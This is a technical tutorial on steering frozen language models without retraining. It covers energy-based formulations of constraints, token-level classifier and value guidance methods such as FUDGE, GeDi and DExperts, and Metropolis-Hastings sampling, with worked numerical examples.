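# Steering frozen language models with energy-based constraints and Metropolis-Hastings sampling

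## Frozen language models and constraints written as energies

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. In an autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, the program reads the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

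p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N−1)

Here x is the text and x₁ to x_N are its tokens. The program generates text by drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama models work this way.

A masked language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts each blanked-out token in a text from the words on both sides. This makes it awkward for writing from left to right but good at suggesting a replacement for one word in a finished sentence.

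Steering a model means getting it to produce text with a chosen property, such as cheerful film reviews, replies without slurs, or a line of exactly twelve syllables. This is usually done by further training, which changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A frozen language model is steered without changing its weights. This is useful in practice because the goal may differ from user to user, change over time, or exist only as an outside evaluator that can be queried but not inspected, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. Training also requires computation and text with the wanted property. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) note in *Mix and Match* that such text may be hard to get or raise privacy problems.

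Asking the model for what one wants is often enough, but it fails most easily when the request concerns the form of the whole text. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a grammatical structure to fill with words, and it added an adjective that the structure did not include. GPT-4 is an old model, so the example is more useful for showing what kind of request causes trouble than for estimating how often current models fail.

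Instead of asking the model for text with a wanted attribute, we can score finished texts and sample according to the score. Classifiers, which many papers call discriminators, do much of this scoring. A classifier is a model that scores how well a text matches the wanted attribute. A sentiment classifier might give a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The frozen language model scores how natural the text is, and the classifier scores the attribute. We then need to combine the two scores and find texts that do well on the combination.

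### From an energy to a probability

An energy is a number E(x) that one attaches to a whole text x. The lower the energy, the more probable the text. The exact relation is

π(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(x′)),

where the sum runs over every possible text x′. The distribution π is the target distribution, the one from which one wants to draw. Z is the normalising constant (physicists say partition function), and its only task is to make the probabilities add up to one.

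The relative probability of two texts depends only on the difference between their energies. The ratio π(x)/π(y) equals exp(E(y) − E(x)), so a text whose energy is lower by one is about 2.7 times as probable, regardless of the other texts. Adding the same constant to every energy changes nothing because, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, it multiplies every weight exp(−E(x)) and Z by the same factor, which cancels. The approach is usable because two texts can be compared without knowing Z, and Metropolis-Hastings sampling needs only such comparisons. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) gives this as one of the main reasons for using the method here.

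An autoregressive model already fits this scheme with E(x) = −log p(x), since exp(−E(x)) is then p(x) and Z equals one. Writing the model as an energy makes it possible to add terms that no left-to-right model contains. This idea predates neural language models. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) traces it to Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2001 "whole sentence exponential models", which scored complete sentences by global features.

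Computing the normalizing constant Z requires a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^N texts of N tokens. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) added a learned energy to a fixed language model, with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and passages of 40 tokens. Even at that length, no more than a couple of sentences, there are about 10^188 possible passages, too many to sum over on any current or future hardware.

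If texts can have any length, Z might not be finite. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) notes in a footnote that it is very hard to tell from an energy model's parameters whether Z is finite. Many papers avoid the problem by fixing a maximum length, which leaves a finite number of texts. Z is also finite when the energy is −log p(x) plus nonnegative penalties, because each text's weight is then at most p(x), so Z is at most one. This bound is not guaranteed for an energy that doesn't include a proper language-model probability.

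### Why attributes of a whole text break left-to-right sampling

It may seem that one could avoid Z by doing what the language model does anyway, drawing one token at a time, only with adjusted probabilities. The adjusted probabilities exist, and it is easy to write them down. Take a partial text s and a candidate next token v. Under the target distribution,

π(v | s) = p(v | s) · F(sv) / F(s).

F(s) is the average of the constraint factor over all the ways the model might finish the text from s. For a yes-or-no requirement, F(s) is the probability that a text starting with s will meet it.

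A small example shows what F does. Suppose a line must end with the word "love", and the model begins 90 per cent of its lines with "The" and 10 per cent with "My". Suppose also that 1 per cent of the lines beginning with "The" end in "love", compared with 20 per cent of those beginning with "My". Then the lines that meet the requirement make up 2.9 per cent of all lines, with 0.9 per cent beginning with "The" and 2 per cent with "My". The requirement on the last word therefore lowers the correct probability of "The" as the first token from 90 per cent to 0.9/2.9, or 31 per cent.

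The two percentages were given in this example. For a real model, we would have to compute them by summing over every line that ends in "love". *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), which uses the same target word, puts the number of terms at roughly V^T for a text of T tokens. The sum that made Z infeasible to compute is therefore needed again for every token drawn. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) note in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that the next-token probabilities of an energy-based model are in effect ratios of normalising constants.

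Computing the sum is #P-hard in general, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves this even when the only requirement is a fixed length. The proof constructs an autoregressive model that first writes m random bits. If those bits satisfy a given logical formula, the model ends the text; otherwise, it writes one more token and then ends. Every next-token probability is quick to compute, since it only takes a check of one set of bits against the formula. But the probability that the text stops right after the bits equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m, so computing it is at least as hard as counting those solutions, which is itself #P-hard.

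Some requirements are still easy to enforce. If the opening words are fixed, the model simply generates the rest from them. Exact sampling is also possible under many constraints if the model has a small fixed memory, as in a Markov chain, where the next word depends only on the previous few. A short table can then summarise all the relevant information about the past. Modern language models have no such summary, because their next token can depend on all the preceding text.

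A bigger model does not always solve the problem either. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) describes distributions in which any single text can be scored quickly but finding the next-token probabilities is NP-hard. It shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, an autoregressive model could match these distributions only if its size grew faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Energy-based models, by contrast, can represent a wide range of distributions and score texts quickly, but they give up fast sampling.

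All of these are worst-case results about models and distributions designed to encode logic puzzles. They do not show that making a film review cheerful is hard in the same sense, and Pachet and Roy observe that language models often come close to a requested metre or rhyme but miss by a syllable. The proofs do rule out a general method that samples exactly from the target distribution, from left to right, with a reasonable amount of computation. Every practical method therefore either approximates F or works on whole texts.

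### Multiplying experts, adding energies

An energy over whole texts still needs a definition of what it contains. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) provides the standard recipe, which multiplies several probability distributions over the same set of outcomes, called experts, and normalizes the product so that it sums to one. In one of Hinton's examples, one expert could check that the tenses in a sentence agree and another that its subject and verb agree in number, and neither would need to model anything else about a good sentence.

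In a product, any one expert can push a sentence's probability close to zero, whereas an average would still give that sentence a decent probability if another expert rated it highly. The product can also be much sharper than each of its members, since each expert needs to assign low probability only to sentences that violate its own constraint.

For two experts p₁ and p₂ with energies E₁ and E₂, the product is proportional to exp(−E₁(x)) · exp(−E₂(x)), which is exp(−(E₁(x) + E₂(x))). Multiplying distributions means adding energies. Hinton also remarked that an expert's output need not be a probability at all, so long as it is positive, and exp(−E) is positive for any finite number E. So any program that returns a score can join in, whether or not anyone knows how it works inside. With a weight for each term, the general form is

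E(x) = a₁E₁(x) + a₂E₂(x) + … + a_kE_k(x).

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, list the targets of current work on large models, each of which is a case of this sum. Raising the model's own probability to a power β multiplies its energy by β. When β is above one, this favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability. Tilting the model by a reward r(x) subtracts r(x) from the energy. Multiplying the probabilities of two language models adds their energies, and dividing one model's probability by the other's subtracts the second energy from the first.

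Mireshghallah and colleagues assembled their energies almost entirely from ready-made parts, and their 2022 system is a convenient catalogue of the terms one meets:

- **Fluency.** With an autoregressive model this is −log p(x). Mireshghallah and colleagues used BERT instead, which gives no direct probability for a whole text. They masked each position in turn, took BERT's raw score for the token that really stood there, added up the scores and reversed the sign. That means one run of BERT per token every time one evaluates the term.
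- **Attribute.** A classifier contributes −log p(attribute | x), which is near zero when it is confident that the attribute is present and grows without limit as its probability falls towards zero.
- **Closeness to a source text.** If the task is to revise a sentence, say to make an informal one formal, the result should keep its content. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the two texts have different tokens. A looser term built on BertScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, tolerates a change of words that preserves the sense.

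To write from a prompt they used the first two terms, and to revise an existing text all of them.

These soft constraints make a text less probable the more it violates them, but never exclude it. A hard constraint gives infinite energy to every text that breaks the rule and adds nothing to the energy of the others. Since exp(−∞) is zero, forbidden texts have probability zero, and each text x in the permitted set S has target probability p(x)/p(S), where p(S) is the probability that the model produces a permitted text unaided. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise talk as it did before.

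Conditioning in this way keeps the permitted texts in the same proportions as in the original model, and it is the only method that does, according to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025). *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses such yes-or-no factors to control the grammar of texts for language learners.

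An obvious way to sample under a hard constraint is to let the model write a text, discard it if it breaks the rule, and try again. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses this procedure to define the target for yes-or-no constraints. The procedure is exact and takes 1/p(S) attempts on average. It is sufficient when one text in ten qualifies, but at one in 100,000 it discards nearly everything the model writes. A hard constraint also makes the search harder because it scores a near miss the same as any other failure.

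### What the weight on a classifier means

The most common energy in this field has two terms, a language model and one classifier:

E(x) = −log p(x) − a · log p(attribute | x).

The target is then proportional to p(x) · p(attribute | x)^a. At a = 0 the classifier has no influence and the target is the original model. At a = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, with the language model as the prior and the classifier as the likelihood. The target is the posterior, which is the distribution of texts from the model given that the text has the attribute. Xefteri and colleagues note that in this case Z is the probability that a text from the model has the attribute.

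Three texts are enough to see how the weight works. Let the model produce only these, with the probabilities and classifier scores below.

| | Model probability | Classifier score | Target at a = 1 | Target at a = 4 | Target at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 85% | 52% | 2% |
| Text B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Text C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 12% | 48% | 98% |

At a = 1 the three products are 0.35, 0.0125 and 0.0475. They add up to Z = 0.41, and dividing each by Z gives the percentages. The classifier nearly eliminates text B, but the share of text A, to which it assigns a probability of 0.5, rises from 70 to 85 per cent. This is the correct Bayesian result. Text A is 14 times as common as text C and about half as likely to have the attribute, so most of the texts with the attribute are copies of A.

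People who ask for cheerful reviews usually want texts that are clearly cheerful, so they use larger weights. Setting a = 4 treats the classifier's score as if four independent classifiers had all returned it, although there is only one and it has no extra information. Texts A and C become equally likely at a weight of about 4.1. By a = 10, nearly every sample is text C, which the model on its own would write one time in twenty. The average classifier score of a sample rises from 0.41 in the original model to 0.54, 0.72 and 0.94 at the three weights, but the samples move away from what the model would naturally write and depend more on the classifier being right about text C.

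A hard constraint that forbids every text scoring below 0.5 would instead leave only A and C, at 93 and 7 per cent. Their ratio would still be 14 to 1, even though C passes the test easily and A only just passes.

The weight a also sets the trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model. Suppose we want the distribution that maximizes average reward minus λ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, where the divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. That distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(R(x)/λ), where R(x) is the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score, this is the target above with a = 1/λ, so a larger weight on the classifier means a smaller penalty for departing from the original model. Entesari and colleagues start from this target in their work on frozen models of roughly 1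 to 14 billion parameters. Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of *retraining* chatbots, has the same target when it includes the usual penalty for departing from the original model. Without the penalty, the optimal distribution produces only the texts with the highest reward and loses the original model's variety.

The Bayesian reading holds only if the energy terms correspond to log-probabilities. A sum of raw BERT scores, used as a fluency term, is not a log-probability, and a count of changed words is not comparable with either. In an energy like that of Mireshghallah and colleagues, a weight of one therefore has no special status, and users have to tune the weights by looking at the results.

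### Two questions to keep apart

The energy may fail to describe what its author wants, or the sampler may fail to draw from the distribution that the energy defines. Korbak and colleagues called the first problem "modelling" and the second "inference". They argued that the main advantage of the probabilistic view is that it keeps the two separate, so one can choose a target without deciding how to reach it.

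The three texts show how easily a fault in the energy can be confused with a fault in the sampler. A user who wants text C may keep getting text A with either a = 1 or a = 10. If a = 1, the sampler works but the energy favors the wrong text, so a longer run would not help. If a = 10, the energy may be good and the sampler may have started at A and never reached C, in which case changing the weights would address the wrong fault.

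A sampler is called faithful if its long-run distribution is exactly the target distribution. A faithful sampler can still be slow, because it may need many steps to get close to that distribution. Faithfulness also does not guarantee good text. Du and colleagues point out that an unfaithful sampler may do well because its biases are helpful, so experiments are needed to determine whether faithfulness improves results. In their own experiments, the faithful samplers generally did better.

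With a classifier in the energy, it is hard to test the sampler alone because nobody knows the true target. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using hard constraints that a simple text search can check, such as whether a reply contains a profanity or a Chinese character. These rules define the constraints exactly. They drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and kept the replies that met each rule as true samples from the target. They then compared prompting, steering vectors and several kinds of fine-tuning on 21 tasks, with rules satisfied by between one in ten and one in 100,000 replies. No method was both efficient and faithful to the target. The methods that used less computation stayed far from the target even when given more, and those that came closer had to sample the model so often that they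 lost most of the computational saving. The study did not test Metropolis-Hastings, but it shows that sampling can remain unsolved even with a small model and an exactly specified energy.

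## Guiding each next token with a classifier

The main alternative to sampling whole texts keeps the model's usual left-to-right procedure and changes the next-token probabilities at each step. The correct change is the next-token rule given earlier, which for an attribute is Bayes' rule. Its lookahead term F(sv) becomes p(attribute | sv), the chance that the frozen model, continuing from the prefix s and the token v, ends up with a text that has the attribute:

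p(v | s, attribute) = p(v | s) · p(attribute | sv) / p(attribute | s).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so we can multiply the model's probability for each token by p(attribute | sv) and rescale the results to sum to one.

With a perfect classifier of partial texts, applying this rule at every step gives exact samples, so no search is needed. If we multiply the steps together, each numerator p(attribute | sv) except the last cancels the denominator of the next step. This leaves p(x) · p(attribute | x) / p(attribute), which is the posterior over whole texts. All the error therefore comes from judging unfinished texts.

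Checking each prefix can take far fewer attempts than generating whole texts and discarding those that fail. Suppose an attribute requires one particular token out of two equally likely ones at each of 40 positions. Discarding whole texts until one qualifies takes about 10^12 attempts, whereas checking each prefix with a perfect classifier takes about two tries per position. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the gap can be exponential, but they add that the perfect classifier is usually intractable to compute.

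### What purely local rules get wrong

The crudest way to judge a partial text is to check whether it already breaks the rule. Grammar-constrained decoding, a common way to make models write valid code, does this at each step. It sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest. The output is always valid in form, but each decision remains local, as *GrammarRL* (2026) notes.

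Suppose the model gives the next token A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. A leads to a valid text 1 per cent of the time, and B 90 per cent of the time. Neither token violates the grammar immediately, so blocking invalid tokens leaves A at 90 per cent. Exact sampling multiplies each token's probability by its chance of leading to a valid text, which gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The correct probability of A is therefore 0.009/0.099, or about 9 per cent. If the sampler chooses A, later blocking forces the text into one of the rare valid continuations. The output satisfies the grammar, but texts that begin with A appear about ten times as often as they should.

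The distortion also occurs with less lopsided numbers. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) takes a model that writes three random binary digits and requires exactly one of them to be 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. Local blocking produces them with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because half of the samples start with 1 although only one valid string does. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) finds the same cause in an example with 17 equally likely valid strings. The check tests whether the prefix fits the grammar, but not how likely it is to lead to a valid ending. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens and a larger one verify them.

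### How the methods judge an unfinished text

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers a model by changing its keys and values, the stored internal vectors through which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. A small classifier scores the model's activations, and the gradient of that score shows how to move the stored vectors to raise it. PPLM takes 3 to 10 such steps per token, with a penalty for straying from the original predictions, and then draws the token from the altered predictions. The objective is greedy because it considers the score only just after the next token. PPLM therefore uses the score of the text so far in place of the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute.

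Human raters judged 11 per cent of ordinary samples from a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model to be on the requested topic, compared with 47 per cent of samples steered by PPLM. Keeping the best of several ordinary samples reached only 16 per cent. For sentiment, PPLM raised accuracy from 19 to 40 per cent, but keeping the best of several ordinary samples did just as well, at 42 per cent, without the drop in fluency. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to how often the model produces the wanted sentiment without steering. Combining the two methods raised sentiment accuracy to 74 per cent.

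*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. Yang and Klein cut each labelled text at every position and gave each prefix the label of the finished text. If 30 per cent of the texts that continue from a prefix have the attribute, the best prediction for that prefix is 0.3, so the classifier learns p(attribute | prefix) without summing over continuations. This probability applies to the frozen model only if the training texts come from that model. For poetry, Yang and Klein used 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium. For formal translation, they used a separate dataset labelled for formality, so the classifier learned from the endings in that dataset rather than those the translation model would write.

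In the poetry test, FUDGE received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for a fine-tuned model and zero for PPLM. One couplet illustrates the lookahead. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, and after seven syllables "clear" was already a reasonable next word. FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. The constraint reduced fluency. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 44 to 71.

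An ordinary classifier has to run once for each candidate token, which is why Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable ones. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had already found a way to score the whole vocabulary. They trained a small language model on labelled text so that it can write with the attribute or without it, depending on a label at the start. Bayes' rule turns this into a classifier:

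p(attribute | sv) = P₁ · p(sv | with) / (P₁ · p(sv | with) + P₀ · p(sv | without)),

where P₁ and P₀ are the prior probabilities of the two labels. One run per label gives the answer for every v. An autoregressive model's probability for a prefix already includes all the ways in which the text might end, so this formula does look ahead, to the extent that the small model is accurate. Words typical of the training data also cancel out. A model trained on film reviews overrates "cinematic" under both labels, and the ratio removes most of that preference.

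GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token with GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.1 for PPLM. Krause and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length, raised the classifier's output to a power above one and removed low-scoring tokens. These changes strengthen control, but the samples no longer follow the Bayesian posterior.

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, has no explicit classifier. It uses an expert, a small language model fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text without it. The next-token scores before conversion to probabilities are called logits, and DExperts adds α times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits to those of the frozen model. In terms of probabilities, each token's weight is

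p(v | s) · (p_expert(v | s) / p_anti(v | s))^α.

If both small models were perfect, the ratio would be proportional to the odds of the attribute, p/(1 − p), whereas Bayes' rule uses p itself. The difference matters when p is high. A token that raises the probability of harmless text from 0.90 to 0.99 gains a factor of 1.1 under Bayes' rule but 11 under DExperts with α = 1. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 against toxicity.

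That extra force was effective at reducing toxicity. Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automatic scorer found at least one toxic continuation for 52 per cent of the prompts without guidance, 22 per cent with GeDi and 13 per cent with DExperts. DExperts also raised perplexity less, from 25 to 32, while GeDi raised it to 60. With about 650 toxic comments as training data, DExperts matched GeDi's level of toxicity.

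Multiplying next-token distributions does not give the product of whole-text distributions that Hinton described. The whole-text product has a single normalising constant, while DExperts rescales at every step by an amount that depends on the prefix. The same difference arises with autoregressive reward models, a newer family of guides described in *PARM* (2025). These are language models trained on pairs of better and worse replies, and their reward for a reply is the sum of its token log-probabilities. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies one to models that also take images as input. It uses a separate guide because a laboratory may be able to fine-tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters but not one of 70 billion.

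### Value functions and the wrong average

When the goal is a numerical reward, a value function takes the place of FUDGE's classifier and predicts the finished text's reward from a prefix. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained value functions in two ways. One method, as in FUDGE, fits the function to the final rewards of texts from the frozen model. The other trains each prefix's value to equal the average value one token later. To guide generation, they multiplied each token's probability by the exponential of the weighted value of the prefix with that token added.

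A blockwise version draws several continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from it. When the goal was helpful and harmless replies from a small PaLM 2 model, guiding every token brought little improvement, while the blockwise version brought much more but didn't match best-of-N. A likely reason is noise in the value functions. Even on finished replies, they matched human preferences only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model used to train them.

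The methods differ in what someone has to train and in how much of the frozen model must be open:

| Method | What has to be trained | Access to the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | A one-layer classifier on the model's activations, or nothing if a word list defines the topic | Weights, activations and gradients |
| FUDGE | A classifier of prefixes | Next-token probabilities, same tokens as the classifier |
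| GeDi | A small language model with a label for each class | Next-token probabilities, same tokens |
| DExperts | A small expert and a small anti-expert | Next-token probabilities, same tokens |
| Controlled Decoding | A value function for prefixes | Next-token probabilities; samples are enough for the blockwise version |

Steering can work with only partial access to a model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through an interface that returned only the 100 most probable tokens, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52 to 11 per cent. A value function trained for one model can also work on others. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs on two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, and it performed about as well as best-of-N.

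Controlled Decoding has a further problem that better training would not fix. For a target proportional to p(x) · exp(R(x)/λ), the correct factor for a token is the average of exp(R/λ) over its continuations, but Controlled Decoding averages the reward before taking the exponential. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1, while the right earns 1 with a probability of 5 per cent and otherwise 0, so the average reward is higher on the left. If the model is equally likely to take either branch and λ is 0.1, the target puts 99.8 per cent of its probability on the right, because the exponential gives far more weight to the rare texts with reward 1. Controlled Decoding goes left 62 per cent of the time. Mudgal and colleagues note that their rule solves a token-by-token objective that is more restrictive than the whole-text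 one. FUDGE avoids the problem for yes-or-no attributes because it averages the factor itself.

### Results on larger models

Zhou and colleagues trained their guide, Q♯, to predict the distribution of final rewards, from which they could compute the correct average. Their training data included prefixes that the guided model had reached and the frozen model had completed. This matters because guidance leads to prefixes that the frozen model would seldom write. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a guide with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent, and one with 3 billion raised it to 64.1. Controlled Decoding raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.9 to 45.3 per cent, and Q♯ raised it to 46.7. Q♯ also stayed much closer to the original model, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 8.7 against 26.8 for Controlled Decoding.

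These are real gains for a small guide, but Zhou and colleagues achieved a larger one by using the guide to choose among eight finished solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model. This required generating eight times as much text. Accuracy was 54.0 per cent whether or not Q♯ had also guided the writing, so steering added nothing to the gain from selection.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tested what happens when a reward model for finished replies scores partial ones. On 100 general instructions, Qwen3-1.7B earned an average reward of 1.8 without guidance, −9.6 when guided by this reward model, and 5.5 when guided by a value model trained on partial replies. The comparison somewhat favours the value model, which learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while the one used directly had 1.7 billion parameters. But if partial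 replies were as easy to score as finished ones, the smaller size couldn't explain why guidance did worse than no guidance.

Hu and colleagues then applied guidance only where the frozen model was uncertain about the next token. Steering between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens gave the best balance of reward and compute. In some settings, steering 20 per cent was enough for Qwen3 base models to match or beat their developer's instruction-tuned versions. However, the value model was as large as the model it guided, so guidance still added substantial computation.

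### How errors in the judge build up

A small error at each token can become a large one over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that writes random strings of a, b and c, but must never use c. The correct sampler chooses a and b equally often. If the value function rates every prefix ending in a 10 per cent too high, the sampler chooses a 52.4 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 letters that adds about 24 extra a's, more than the usual random variation of about 16. In another of their examples, the value function is right but one token late, so it doesn't help choose the current token and the guided model behaves exactly like the unguided one.

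They address this by allowing backtracking. At each step the sampler either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. If the score of a finished text is exact, the finished texts follow the target distribution in the long run even though the intermediate values are imperfect, but the number of steps required grows at least as fast as the square of the text's length. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70 but did not improve the mix of data types.

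*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) computes the lookahead instead of learning it. For this calculation, it replaces the language model with a hidden Markov model, whose small memory makes it feasible to sum over all possible continuations, and pairs it with a simple classifier. The error then depends on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. The sum would be intractable with an arbitrary neural classifier.

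*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) blocks every token whose estimated probability of leading to a safe ending is below a threshold c, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. An error in the estimate therefore matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. If tokens are instead weighted exponentially by these estimates, an error of 0.1 with a weight of 10 can shift up to 46 per cent of the next-token probability.

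The threshold also limits needless interference. If the frozen model answers every prompt safely 90 per cent of the time and c is 0.3, the filter disturbs at most 4.8 per cent of the replies that would have been safe anyway. This guarantee assumes exact values, so when the values are learned estimates, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe replies. However, the filter doesn't sample from the conditional distribution. In the example with A and B, A should have a probability of 9 per cent, but a threshold of 0.5 removes it entirely and a threshold of 0.005 leaves it at 90 per cent.

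### When token-level guidance is enough

Blocking invalid tokens is exact when every permitted token leaves the same chance of a valid ending. A ban on a rare word nearly meets this condition, because the next token usually has little effect on whether the word would appear later. If the output only needs to be valid and distorted proportions are acceptable, it is enough that the text can always continue without breaking the rule. Yang and Klein point out that rule-based poetry systems can guarantee metre and rhyme this way, but that topic and formality can't be checked word by word.

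Model size matters too. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that a grammar matching the target language helps Gemma-2-2B more than Qwen-2.5-32B. This is probably because the larger model makes fewer errors for the grammar to prevent.

Classifier guidance suits attributes that show in the wording as it appears, such as toxicity, and applications that must display text while the model is still generating it. It is least reliable when the attribute depends on how the text ends and few continuations satisfy it. Suppose the model gives tokens A and B equal probability, and the chance of a valid ending is 1 per cent after A and 10 per cent after B. If the classifier estimates 2 per cent for A, the sampler chooses A 17 per cent of the time instead of 9. An error this small would barely affect the classifier's overall accuracy. A sampler that only moves forward cannot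 replace the token later.

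## Metropolis-Hastings sampling by replacing one token at a time

Metropolis-Hastings sampling starts from a complete text and revises it, so it can replace any token at any time, and a classifier only has to score complete texts. At each step, the sampler draws a changed text x′ from a proposal distribution q(x′ | x), which gives each possible next text a probability that depends on the current text x. It then moves to x′ with a probability called the acceptance probability, and otherwise stays at x. The sequence of texts it visits is called a chain. After a rejection, the current text is counted in the chain again, because the share of steps the chain spends at a text estimates that text's probability.

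Metropolis-Hastings sampling is named after the physicist Nicholas Metropolis and the statistician W. K. Hastings, who published the general form in 1970. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* notes that most early work on text used simple proposals that change one token per step.

### Deriving the acceptance probability

We want a chain that spends a share π(x) of its steps at each text x in the long run. It is enough to make the chain move from x to x′ as often as it moves from x′ to x, for every pair of texts. This condition is called detailed balance:

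π(x) · q(x′ | x) · A(x → x′) = π(x′) · q(x | x′) · A(x′ → x)

Here A is the acceptance probability. The left side is the probability that the chain is at x, proposes x′ and accepts it, and the right side is the probability of the reverse move. If the two sides are equal for every pair of texts, each text loses as much probability per step as it gains, so a chain that follows π at one step still follows it at the next.

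Rearranging the equation gives the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities:

A(x → x′) / A(x′ → x) = π(x′) q(x | x′) / (π(x) q(x′ | x))

This only fixes the ratio. Halving both acceptance probabilities would also satisfy detailed balance, but the sampler would then waste half its accepted moves. The Metropolis-Hastings rule makes both as large as possible by setting the larger one to 1:

A(x → x′) = min(1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / (π(x) q(x′ | x)))

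The normalising constant Z cancels in π(x′)/π(x), which leaves exp(E(x) − E(x′)), so the sampler needs only two energies and two proposal probabilities:

A(x → x′) = min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

If the proposal is symmetric, the last fraction is 1. The sampler then accepts every move to a lower energy and some moves to a higher one, so it can leave a text that is better than all its neighbours. If the proposal isn't symmetric, the fraction corrects for some texts being proposed more often than others.

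### A worked step

Suppose the current text is "The film was bad" and we want a positive review. The energy is −log p(x) − log p(positive | x). Let the language-model term be 10.0 with "bad" and 10.4 with "great", which is slightly less likely here. The classifier gives a probability of being positive of 0.05 with "bad" and 0.95 with "great", which adds 3.0 and 0.05 to the respective energies. The energy is therefore 13.0 with "bad" and 10.45 with "great".

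The sampler masks the last word, and a masked language model gives "bad" a probability of 0.20 and "great" 0.10. If the sampler draws "great", the ratio is

exp(13.0 − 10.45) × 0.20 / 0.10 = 12.8 × 2 = 25.6

The ratio is above 1, so the sampler always accepts the move. If it later proposes going back to "bad", the ratio is 1/25.6, so it accepts that move about 4 per cent of the time.

We can check that these numbers balance. The target makes "great" 12.8 times as probable as "bad". Each time the sampler works on this word, it changes "bad" to "great" with probability 0.10 and "great" to "bad" with probability 0.20 × 0.039, or 0.0078. Since 12.8 × 0.0078 is 0.10, the two changes are equally frequent.

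### What convergence requires

Detailed balance keeps the chain at the target distribution once it is there. To get there from any starting text, the chain must also be able to reach every text with non-zero probability and must not rotate through groups of texts in a fixed cycle. Rejections normally prevent such cycles because they make the chain stay on the same text at irregular times.

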